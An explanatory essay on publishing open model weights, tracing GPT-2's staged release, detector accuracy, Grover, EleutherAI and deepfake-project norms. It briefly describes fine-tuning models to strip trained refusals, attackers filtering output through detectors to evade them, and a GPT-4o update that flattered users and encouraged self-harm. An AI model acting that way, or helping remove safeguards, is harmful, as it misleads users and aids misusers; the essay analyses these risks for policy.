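# Open release of near-frontier generative models, and whether responsible builders can set norms that curb misuse

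## What open release means and what the argument claims

Open release means publishing the weights of a generative AI model, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Some developers do this, while others keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. The dispute over which is safer goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text model GPT-2. It has grown more heated as models have gained the ability to copy voices, produce realistic photographs and break into computer networks. Supporters of open release say that it lets people build protections, and that well-meaning builders can set standards for how others use the technology. Critics say that it gives the same tools to people who ignore those standards, and that nobody can take them back.

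### Models, weights and variants

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Its makers train it on an enormous collection of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Each time its output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the simple calculating units inside it. These strengths are called weights. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing.

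Most users never see a model's weights. A question typed into ChatGPT travels to computers under OpenAI's control, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. A closed model is one that people can reach only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can then run it on their own machine or a rented one without the developer's involvement, and their requests and the answers need not go anywhere else. This suits both a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company and a fraudster who doesn't want the developer to see their requests.

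"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source." Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who call a model open withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot reproduce it. The missing data and code hardly matter for misuse, since the weights are the part a misuser needs.

Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Someone can fine-tune a general model on legal drafts, or on a language with little text online, and get a better tool for that job at a small part of the original cost. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance can also make a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The result is a variant, which is either a modified copy of the model or a small add-on that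 changes its output. People share variants as they do the originals, so a user who wants a particular change often doesn't need to know how to make it.

Much of the argument concerns near-frontier models, which are somewhat less capable than the best models of their day and usually trail them by months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes those months as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to use them to prepare, before similar abilities become available without the same controls.

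### What a developer gives up by releasing

A company that runs a closed model can still act after launch, and nearly everything it can do depends on requests passing through computers it controls. It can scan those requests, notice that one customer keeps asking for malicious code, and close that customer's account. It can add filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. When someone finds a new way around these safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm), the company can fix the problem once for every user. It can also withdraw the model.

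The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. There is no account to close and no traffic to scan. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable its filters. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old file may keep using it, especially if they want the flaw.

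Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It could not reverse that release in the same way, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

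After release, the only safeguards that stay with the model are those the developer built into the weights, chiefly trained refusals and gaps where the model never learned a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning can often undo the refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls release one-directional, meaning that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This view has some credibility because the framework was written jointly for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open weights itself.

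Still, the irreversible part of a release is fairly specific, namely that usable copies of that one model exist, with the abilities it had at release. The developer can decide differently about its next model, and a model host (a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores and distributes models) can take a file down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere.

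*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that customers can also remove safeguards from closed models, because many companies let them fine-tune those models through a service, so a rule aimed only at downloads misses part of the problem. This seems right, but a company that hosts the fine-tuning keeps some control. Thinking Machines, which publishes open weights and also runs such a service, explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it can monitor use and revoke access on the service.

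### The case for release

In July 2026 Microsoft led an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. The signatories grant that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities", and that many outside researchers will find flaws and build safeguards that a few closed companies would miss.

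The wider optimistic case, of which the letter gives a part, runs together three claims that could be true or false independently:

1. Defenders need access to the weights in order to build protective tools. (A defender is anyone who uses a model to detect, block or repair harm, such as a security team, a platform moderator or a researcher.)
2. Those tools reduce harm by more than the release adds to it.
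3. Responsible builders can set norms that reach people inclined to misuse the models.

Whether defenders need published weights depends on what other access they could have. With the weights, a security team can run the model on its own network without revealing its own weaknesses to a supplier, and a researcher can study the inside of the model, which a hosted service does not normally allow. But Thinking Machines lists several arrangements short of publication: early access for selected organisations, hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders, and direct study of the weights by approved researchers. If these would have produced the same tools, defenders did not need open release. These arrangements would disadvantage those nobody thinks to vet, such as a small charity or a student with a good idea.

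The claim about harm is harder to settle because it depends on two quantities that people rarely measure. One is what researchers call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The other is the harm that defensive tools prevent. Tools that defenders would have built anyway, from an older or closed model, should not count in favour of the release. A tool also prevents harm only if someone installs it and it keeps working once attackers know about it. The letter contains no estimate of either quantity.

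The letter does not claim that responsible builders can set norms that curb misuse. Tse and colleagues come close when they write that a broader pool of evaluators can set best practices for beneficial applications, but that is a much weaker claim than saying norms can change the behavior of people who intend harm.

### The case against release

Critics first argue that few criminal groups could afford to train a leading model, but once a developer has published one, they need only the means to run it. Running the largest models still takes considerable resources, which Tse and colleagues think concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. They also describe how this limit fails when a skilled team removes the safeguards once and uploads the modified model for ordinary users to download.

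A developer can correct too much caution by publishing later, but cannot take back a model once it is openly released. On its own, this irreversibility favours waiting whenever the danger is unclear. However, waiting also does harm if defenders lack the tools they need, and the claim about access concerns how much harm it does.

Attackers can also move faster than defenders. An attacker can use a new model on the day it appears and needs to find only one weakness, while a defending institution has to choose a tool, pay for it, test it, and get everyone who runs the affected system to update. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, replied to the letter three days after its date and disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus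 into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years at best. Thinking Machines similarly worries that a model could speed up attacks on large numbers of software systems that nobody has yet repaired.

Amodei presented this as at least as likely as the opposite, not as established. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but he did not ask for a ban. Companies on both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with open models, and the letter's signatories include chip makers, cloud companies and model hosts that stand to gain when more people run them. The disputed facts differ between fields, so a good result for defenders in one field is weak evidence about another.

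### Where a norm can act

A norm here is a shared expectation about releasing, hosting or using models. People uphold it by approval, criticism or exclusion, not only by law. It can take effect in four places: the developer's release decision, the licence, the model host and the user community.

Developers decide whether to release a model before any outsider has a copy, so a norm governing that decision constrains even people who reject it, because they cannot download an unpublished model. One such norm is staged release, in which the developer publishes weaker versions, or gives selected partners access, before releasing the full weights. But other developers can undermine the norm. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open.

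A behavioural-use licence permits free use of a model but forbids listed harmful uses. It works on people who have something to lose. A company with lawyers and customers will probably read the list, but an anonymous harasser will not. Özcan and colleagues say the enforceability of such terms is often limited, and Tse and colleagues add that the restrictions do not reliably carry over when someone modifies a model and uploads the result.

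Misusers want a convenient place to find models and variants, and model hosts control that place. Hosts can remove variants made for harm or ask for identification before a download. These measures take a determined person some effort to get around and may stop a casual one.

The user community consists of the people who trade variants, instructions and advice. They can discourage misuse by refusing to help with a project or banning its maker from a forum, but this hurts the maker only if he or she depends on them. A community can just as well encourage misuse. Casper and colleagues note that people already make and share variants specifically to disable safeguards.

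A norm that only well-meaning people follow still does some good. For example, developers who leave the supplied filters on will have fewer accidents. But the optimistic case also requires a norm to hinder people who reject it. Persuasion may work on people who misuse a model mainly because nobody around them objects. A norm can hinder the rest only if the people who follow it control something that misusers need. That includes the weights before release, and hosting, technical help and perhaps rented computing power afterwards. The number of developers who adopt a licence is therefore weak evidence that norms curb misuse. Better evidence would be misusers who gave up or had to work noticeably harder.

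### A voice-cloning model as an example

A voice-cloning model takes a short recording of someone speaking and reads out any text in that voice. An author can use it to narrate an audiobook without spending weeks in a studio, and a phone scammer can use it to pose as somebody's grandson who urgently needs money.

When VoiceCraft's developers released the model, one such example, in 2024, they argued that openness would speed up work on countermeasures, The Decoder reported. A bank building a detector, a program that estimates whether a recording came from a model, needs many cloned recordings, and with the weights it can make as many as it likes. If a paid service would supply enough of them, the bank does not need the weights. The finished detector reduces harm only if it flags the call before the customer sends the money and still works when callers switch to another model. For the release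 to reduce fraud overall, the detector must prevent more fraud than the release made possible.

One example of norms in practice is Microsoft's speech model *VibeVoice* (2025), which the company released openly on 25 August. Eleven days later, Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code from its own page after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". A copy of a larger version, outside Microsoft's account, was still online in August 2026. The page for that copy, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, prohibits imitating a real person without "explicit, recorded consent" and lists a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark among its protections. It also supplies ready-made code for cloning a voice from a recording, and the consent rule restrains only users who choose to follow it.

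Microsoft applies the same rule to a closed model. *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) requires a customer who wants to clone a voice to apply for access, get approval, and upload a recorded statement of consent from the speaker. A fraudster could try to forge the statement, but would have to deceive Microsoft, which could still cut off access afterwards.

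## GPT-2 and the first test of release for detection, 2019 to 2020

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any prompt for several coherent paragraphs. The company published a small version and held back the larger ones because it feared misuse. Over the next nine months it released the rest in steps, while other researchers built detectors for machine-written text, made their own copies of the model, and argued about whether holding it back had achieved anything. Detection was the protective use most of them had in mind, so the episode is an early test of whether defenders needed the weights and whether their tools were good enough to matter.

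### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters (roughly, the model's individual weights). Larger versions wrote more coherently, and the company expected them to be more useful to people who wanted to misuse them too. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report written mostly by OpenAI staff, lists the uses that worried the company: generating fake news, impersonating people in email, and automating abusive posts on social media.

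| Month in 2019 | Size released | What OpenAI published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | A paper; it withheld the other models and the training data |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

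The gaps between releases let OpenAI watch what people did with a smaller model before deciding whether to release a larger one. They also gave everyone else time to get used to the idea that a machine might have written what they were reading.

Defenders needed GPT-2's weights for some detection work, but not all of it. The sample texts that OpenAI published in May included output from the two models it was still withholding, so anyone could train a detector on the largest model's writing six months before its weights came out. However, researchers who had only the samples could not fine-tune the model or change the settings used to generate text, and both turned out to affect detection a great deal.

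OpenAI gave four outside institutions closer access to GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's articles, the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied extremist uses, the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The standard agreement allowed internal research only and required a progress update every four weeks. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and get written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

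These partnerships took a lot of negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard way of sharing models would suit everyone. In practice, this limits early access as a substitute for publication, as does the developer's control over who examines its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the examiners instead, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering result.

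### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch first tested articles hand-picked from GPT-2's better output. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

In their next survey, no human edited the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was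 not statistically significant.

Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought a machine had produced it. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

OpenAI said in November that these scores made it more inclined to publish the largest model, since readers found it only slightly more credible than the one already out. This reasoning about marginal risk is sound but limited, because the baseline was OpenAI's own previous release, and a developer that releases in small enough steps can judge each one harmless compared with the last. The larger jump, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the model OpenAI had published in August, and the survey that measured this jump is dated October.

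The Middlebury researchers asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They assembled four sets of texts (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist), fine-tuned a copy of the model on each, and collected about 50 passages from each copy. They began each passage with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then fed the model's last sentence back to it three times. They compared the distinctive vocabulary of the outputs and the source texts, and checked whether a program could sort the outputs by topic.

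The variants quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of their sources, but they made some odd mistakes. For example, the white supremacist variant produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos in its training set restates its opponents' arguments. The experiment showed that fine-tuning could make a general model produce fairly consistent propaganda, but it didn't measure whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

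OpenAI monitored public websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people who seemed to know little about machine learning, and no sign that they had written any code. In November it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The monitoring covered places where amateurs talk, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss skilled criminals and states. It also covered months when OpenAI had not made the strongest versions publicly available. The finding is therefore equally consistent with withholding having worked and with GPT-2 having been of little use to people with bad intentions. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, revisited the decision five years later. In a passage highlighted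 by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, he drew a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what is coming and still be badly wrong about when.

### A 95% accurate detector

OpenAI gave detection as a reason for publishing the largest model, and released a detector the same day. It built the detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model that analyzes text but does not generate it, to tell GPT-2's output from human-written web pages. The detector correctly classified about 95% of a test set containing 5,000 texts of each kind.

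Half of that test set was machine-written, unlike the posts a forum moderator sees. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive and 100 of them, or 1%, come from a model. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag 95 of the model's posts and 495 of the 9,900 human posts. Only 16% of the 590 flagged posts would be machine-written, so a moderator who deleted them all would mostly be deleting people's writing.

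The problem comes from the base rate, the share of texts that are generated. In OpenAI's evenly split test, the same error rates would have made 95% of flags correct. When only 1% of texts are generated, the detector needs a much lower false alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag about 10 of the 9,900 human texts, and roughly nine in ten flags would be correct.

In August, OpenAI wrote that a detector in real use would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate, and in November it said that the detector's 95% accuracy was too low for it to be used alone. It recommended combining detection with human judgment and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address. Platforms already used such signals against human spammers and didn't need a published model to do so.

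The 95% also depended on how GPT-2 had produced the text. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate setting limits which words the program may pick. One common setting allows only the 40 most likely words. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on text written under this limit recognised similar text about 99% of the time, but did no better than guessing on text written without it. Training the detector on more varied output largely fixed this. Fine-tuning GPT-2 also made detection harder. The accuracy of an early method that used GPT-2 to detect its own output fell from about 84% to 76% after the researchers fine-tuned the generating model on Amazon reviews.

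These results give some support to the claim about access. A defender who can run and alter the model can generate text under many settings and train a detector on all of it. But OpenAI did this work before it published the weights. It also acknowledged that an attacker with a copy of the detector can check each text and post only those it doesn't flag.

### Grover and the case for publishing the generator

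In May 2019, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had made the stronger claim that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself. They argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that researchers should therefore publish strong generators.

They built a fake-news writer called Grover to test this. It had the same basic design as GPT-2 and came in three sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, divided into web domain, date, authors, headline and body, so that it could write any of these parts from the others. Someone could enter a headline about vaccines and the name of a newspaper, get a full article in that paper's style, and then have Grover invent the author. Human raters gave articles from propaganda sites an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness,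 and gave Grover's rewrites of them 2.42.

Zellers and colleagues built a detector by training a slightly earlier saved copy of Grover to label articles as written by a human or a machine, using 5,000 of each. It reached 92% accuracy on articles by the largest Grover, while they reported 73% for the best existing detectors.

Much of that gap came from size, because the detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, far more than any of its rivals. Among detectors of around 350 million parameters, all tested on text from the largest Grover, the Grover version led by about nine points. It scored 79.5%, compared with 70.1% for one based on GPT-2 and 68.0% for one based on BERT, a Google model for analysing text.

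The paper attributes the remaining lead to how programs choose words. If a program picks freely from all the words a model considers possible, it sometimes chooses a poor one, and the text drifts away from normal language. Most programs therefore exclude unlikely words, for example by keeping only the most likely ones that together account for 96% of the probability. Human writers sometimes use the excluded words. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of falling inside the permitted set, the chance that a 100-word passage stays entirely inside it is 0.96^100, or under 2%. A machine using the cut-off always stays inside it. A detector that shares the generator's probabilities can identify where the cut-off falls, while one with different probabilities can locate it only roughly.

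The advantage shrinks when the detector is unfamiliar with the generator. When it had seen very few articles from the largest Grover, its accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised accuracy to about 78%. Detection also depended on the attacker's choice of cut-off, and was hardest when the generator kept between 94% and 98% of the probability. Grover did transfer well to at least one unfamiliar model, identifying news articles by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy.

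This did not last when the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts. In a small test, Grover labelled most of the output as human. But it almost never mislabelled real human writing. The researchers reasoned that if a detector raises practically no false alarms, even one or two flags per hundred posts from the same network give an analyst reason to look closer. This is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem, but it needs a very low false alarm rate, because at 1% an innocent network would produce about as many flags.

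OpenAI's detector work partly contradicted the Grover result. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector built on RoBERTa was consistently more accurate on GPT-2's text than one of similar size built on GPT-2. Both teams' results support the view that a detector needs many examples from the model whose text it will have to detect, or from a closely related one. Publishing the model's weights is one way to supply those examples.

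The Grover team published the code and the two smaller models, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Rowan Zellers defended this in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). He thought that existing generators were too hard to control to do serious damage, and that a determined adversary could train its own, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train. He argued that letting researchers use the model without seeing the weights would either fail to stop misuse or hinder defensive work.

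Zellers acknowledged that this arrangement was weak as a norm, because his team had written its rules alone and another team with a larger model could write different ones. He suggested that researchers might study a smaller version of a risky model and have reviewers vote on whether to release the full one.

### Two student copies

OpenAI's example influenced other developers. The startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator no larger than the GPT-2 and Grover models already public, and Hugging Face held back a large model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It could not order any of them to wait, but nobody had yet published a model of the largest size.

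Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, made the first replication of GPT-2's 1.5B model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, with Google supplying most of the computing power free. On 6 June 2019 Leahy (2019) posted a long essay in favour of publishing the model. He said he would release it on 1 July unless someone convinced him otherwise.

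Three OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour. He found them respectful and open but still intended to publish. He changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2, but he was persuaded that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. On 13 June he announced that he would not release his copy. Long extracts from his explanation appear in *the hacker learns to trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

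So a norm changed someone's behavior within a week, without any threat. But Leahy had publicly asked people to argue with him, and he never meant any harm. He also gave up very little. In *Addendum*, posted the same day, he reported that his model was much worse than OpenAI's. On a standard test of prediction, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his copy scored 43.79. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, although he thought it might save someone else computing time. Commenters on LessWrong called the gesture symbolic, which is fair, since one of Leahy's own reasons for holding the model back was the message it would send.

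The second copy came out in August. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as the original. They published the weights, arguing that if two students could copy the model, a great many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay protected nobody. They also argued that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best known means of catching machine-written text.

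The students had adapted Grover's code and reused most of its training settings. Grover's release, which was meant to help detection, had also made it easier to copy a model that another lab was withholding. If replication was easy, that was partly because of what earlier researchers had chosen to publish, though this doesn't show that releasing Grover was a mistake.

The two cases suggest that OpenAI could influence people who accepted its reasons or wanted its approval, but not people who thought those reasons were wrong. One such person who can build the model is enough to undo a norm of withholding. By November other developers had published language models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

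The number of people able to ignore such a norm also grows as computing gets cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program that, by May 2024, could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for about $20.

Staged release remained at least a recommendation after GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists it among the methods that experts still advised, and warns that serious research on social effects can take months or years. The term has also become vaguer. The LessWrong post *Staged release* points out that people now often use it for a closed model that a company opens to a few customers first.

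### The analogy with software flaws

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", after the practice of telling a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate release of his team's language model by comparing it to security research, where people need access to dangerous tools to guard against them.

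*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the comparison holds. It treats the effect of publication on misuse as attackers' gain minus defenders' gain. Attackers' gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which the paper calls counterfactual possession, and on whether they can use it. Defenders' gain depends on both of these and also on whether people work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and whether it reaches everyone who needs it.

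Publication therefore helps some attackers far more than others. It does little for a state agency that can train its own model, or for someone who cannot run a model at all. It most helps those who can use the work but couldn't have produced it. Solaiman and colleagues had similarly expected the staged release of GPT-2 to affect mainly attackers of low and middling skill.

Software flaws meet nearly all of these conditions. Attackers can often find a flaw independently, so secrecy gives little protection. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Disclosure also prompts the company to act. Publishing after a short delay therefore generally helps defenders more than attackers.

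Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same was true of AI, because many misuses of AI exploit the way people deal with one another. They describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. This exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and nearly universal, and which no software update can stop. Even warning the public that text or speech may be fake has a drawback, since people may then distrust what is true.

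Their closest parallel is a 2003 case in which a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Publishing such flaws was customary in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand, building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe gave two reasons for caution about treating detectors as the patch, as a supporter of release could propose. First, attackers can train a generator against a detector or use the detector to filter their output. The Grover team had found that articles that survived this filtering were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. Second, a working detector may be impractical. One that caught the fake executive would have to monitor ordinary telephone calls, would use a lot of computing power, and would sometimes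 flag real callers as fake.

They also questioned how much publication helps defenders. The defender is often a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could probably have produced the work itself, while many attackers could not. In such cases, publication helps attackers more. The argument is weaker for defenders without such resources, including the university teams that applied for Grover.

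The students behind OpenGPT-2 had argued that others could easily build the same model. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should set aside the related excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway, and ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for choosing a norm, since otherwise every developer could justify a release by pointing to the next developer. It helps less in judging the effect of a particular release, which added little harm if an equivalent model really was about to appear.

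They tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They offered no measurements, and GPT-2's release could not have provided any, since OpenAI had seen almost no misuse and no detector had prevented a known harm. They left out the ordinary benefits of open science, which might outweigh a loss in security. They did not apply the conclusion to every kind of model. By their reasoning, publication should help defence more when the weakness under attack is in software that someone can patch.

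## Open builders write their own rules, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020 but did not publish its weights. EleutherAI began that July as a server on the chat service Discord, where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to build an open version. Leahy was the student who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 a year earlier. The group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model, though at 20 billion parameters it was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

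Volunteers like these had no customers to screen or accounts to close, so they could influence how people used their work only through persuasion, forum rules and licences, or by relying on the sites that hosted their files.

### Why EleutherAI released its models

Leahy defended the releases on the group's blog after people raised concerns about misuse, InfoQ (2021) reported. The post gives three main reasons: safety researchers needed access to large models, other people would build such models anyway, and withholding the models would not fix the public's vulnerability to disinformation.

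EleutherAI thought the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be a larger version of existing language models, built without any new scientific idea. If so, researchers could learn about future dangers by studying existing models. They would need large ones, because some abilities appear only at larger sizes, and they would need the weights for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study. It wanted the research done before more dangerous models arrived.

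Interpretability research needs a model's weights, but that is a reason to give them to researchers, not necessarily to publish them. The Grover team had shared its largest model with researchers without publishing it. Biderman, a leading member of EleutherAI, later said in a statement to US senators that the group's founders thought withholding GPT-3 had stifled research on such models' limitations and biases. EleutherAI particularly wanted to reach researchers with few resources. An application process would probably have missed some of them, which is the best reason for preferring publication.

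The benefit in this argument is a better understanding of future models, which is different from better detectors. That understanding does not help a forum that somebody is flooding with GPT-J spam, so the release could increase misuse in the meantime even if EleutherAI is right about research.

On the second reason, EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that enlarging a known design was enough. "The only secret was that it was possible," EleutherAI wrote. It listed six large models that other organisations had already built, and argued that if volunteers using donated computing could do the same, nearly anyone could. It also argued that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody can keep the technology from them. Leahy told VentureBeat that cheap, convincing digital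 content was "part of an inevitable trend" that one group's decision would not meaningfully change.

The list shows that well-funded organisations could train such models, but not that someone without money or expertise could get one. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued that publication makes the most difference where people can use a model but could not have produced it. EleutherAI's answer depends on those people doing little of the harm, and EleutherAI gives no data on this. That is plausible for state propaganda, but much less so for sexual images of real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the image model Stable Diffusion soon let users with little skill produce such images.

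EleutherAI also argued that language models were only the latest tool for attacking people's shared sense of what is true. It compared them to Photoshop, which society did not ban. It said that restricting access would leave the weakness in place and hamper research into countermeasures. But delaying access could still reduce the number of attacks while researchers work on countermeasures, and EleutherAI's post named none that were ready.

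EleutherAI ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. A model with a quadrillion parameters would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the post gives no rule for the models in between.

### Inside a deepfake project

Developers of face-swapping software also believed the technology was inevitable, and they had a more immediate problem with misuse. Their programs make deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. A 2019 study found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

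Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of one such project, which they do not name, for *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*. A project leader posted the invitation on the project's chat server. The interviewees were all men and included developers, moderators, hobbyists and professional video makers. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers also observed the chat room and the project's work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They then grouped what people had said by theme.

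The researchers chose this project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, and people who volunteer to discuss ethics may be more scrupulous than their colleagues. We therefore cannot infer from the study how common these views were. It is more useful as a favourable case, since these builders wanted to prevent abuse.

The project's public statement welcomes artistic, educational and political uses and refuses support for non-consensual or illegal ones. On its chat server, moderators could ban without further warning anyone who even discussed sexual content. Leaders also banned people who asked for help with pornographic deepfakes. The manifesto for the program Faceswap, reprinted in Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, is one example of such a public statement. It declares that deepfakes are "not for changing faces without consent".

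Contributors felt they could prevent harm caused by bad code, because anyone can inspect an open program. One participant contrasted this with a closed face-swapping app whose maker had hidden software in it to mine cryptocurrency on users' computers. But a program that works perfectly can still be used for abuse, and most contributors thought they could only discourage such use, not stop it.

One reason was the project's licence, the GNU General Public License. It lets people use the code for any purpose, a right that free-software advocates call Freedom 0, and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. A project leader complained that this left him with very limited control, although he had helped choose the licence. Changing it would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous.

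Leaders had discussed a filter against pornographic content and a watermark that would identify the videos as fake. Many participants saw no point, since anyone could delete the filter from open code. One leader also feared that users would move to an unfiltered copy run by people with no ethical guidelines or moderation. But another participant thought a filter would stop many users, because people who want this kind of pornography mostly care about the result and don't know how the program works. This argument seems stronger where abusers lack skill, at least until somebody shares an equally easy-to-use unfiltered version.

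The sense of inevitability made such measures seem even less worthwhile. Participants pointed out that if they deleted everything, people would use one of several competing programs, an excuse that members of those projects could also give.

Widder and colleagues write that the rules were having "clear effects", but their evidence is mainly that users believed the developers were doing all they could. They did not measure whether anyone made fewer abusive videos. One leader acknowledged that people planning to make such videos would not reveal it. Another, who needed the crash reports the software sent him to fix bugs, sometimes found pornographic uses in them and tried not to look.

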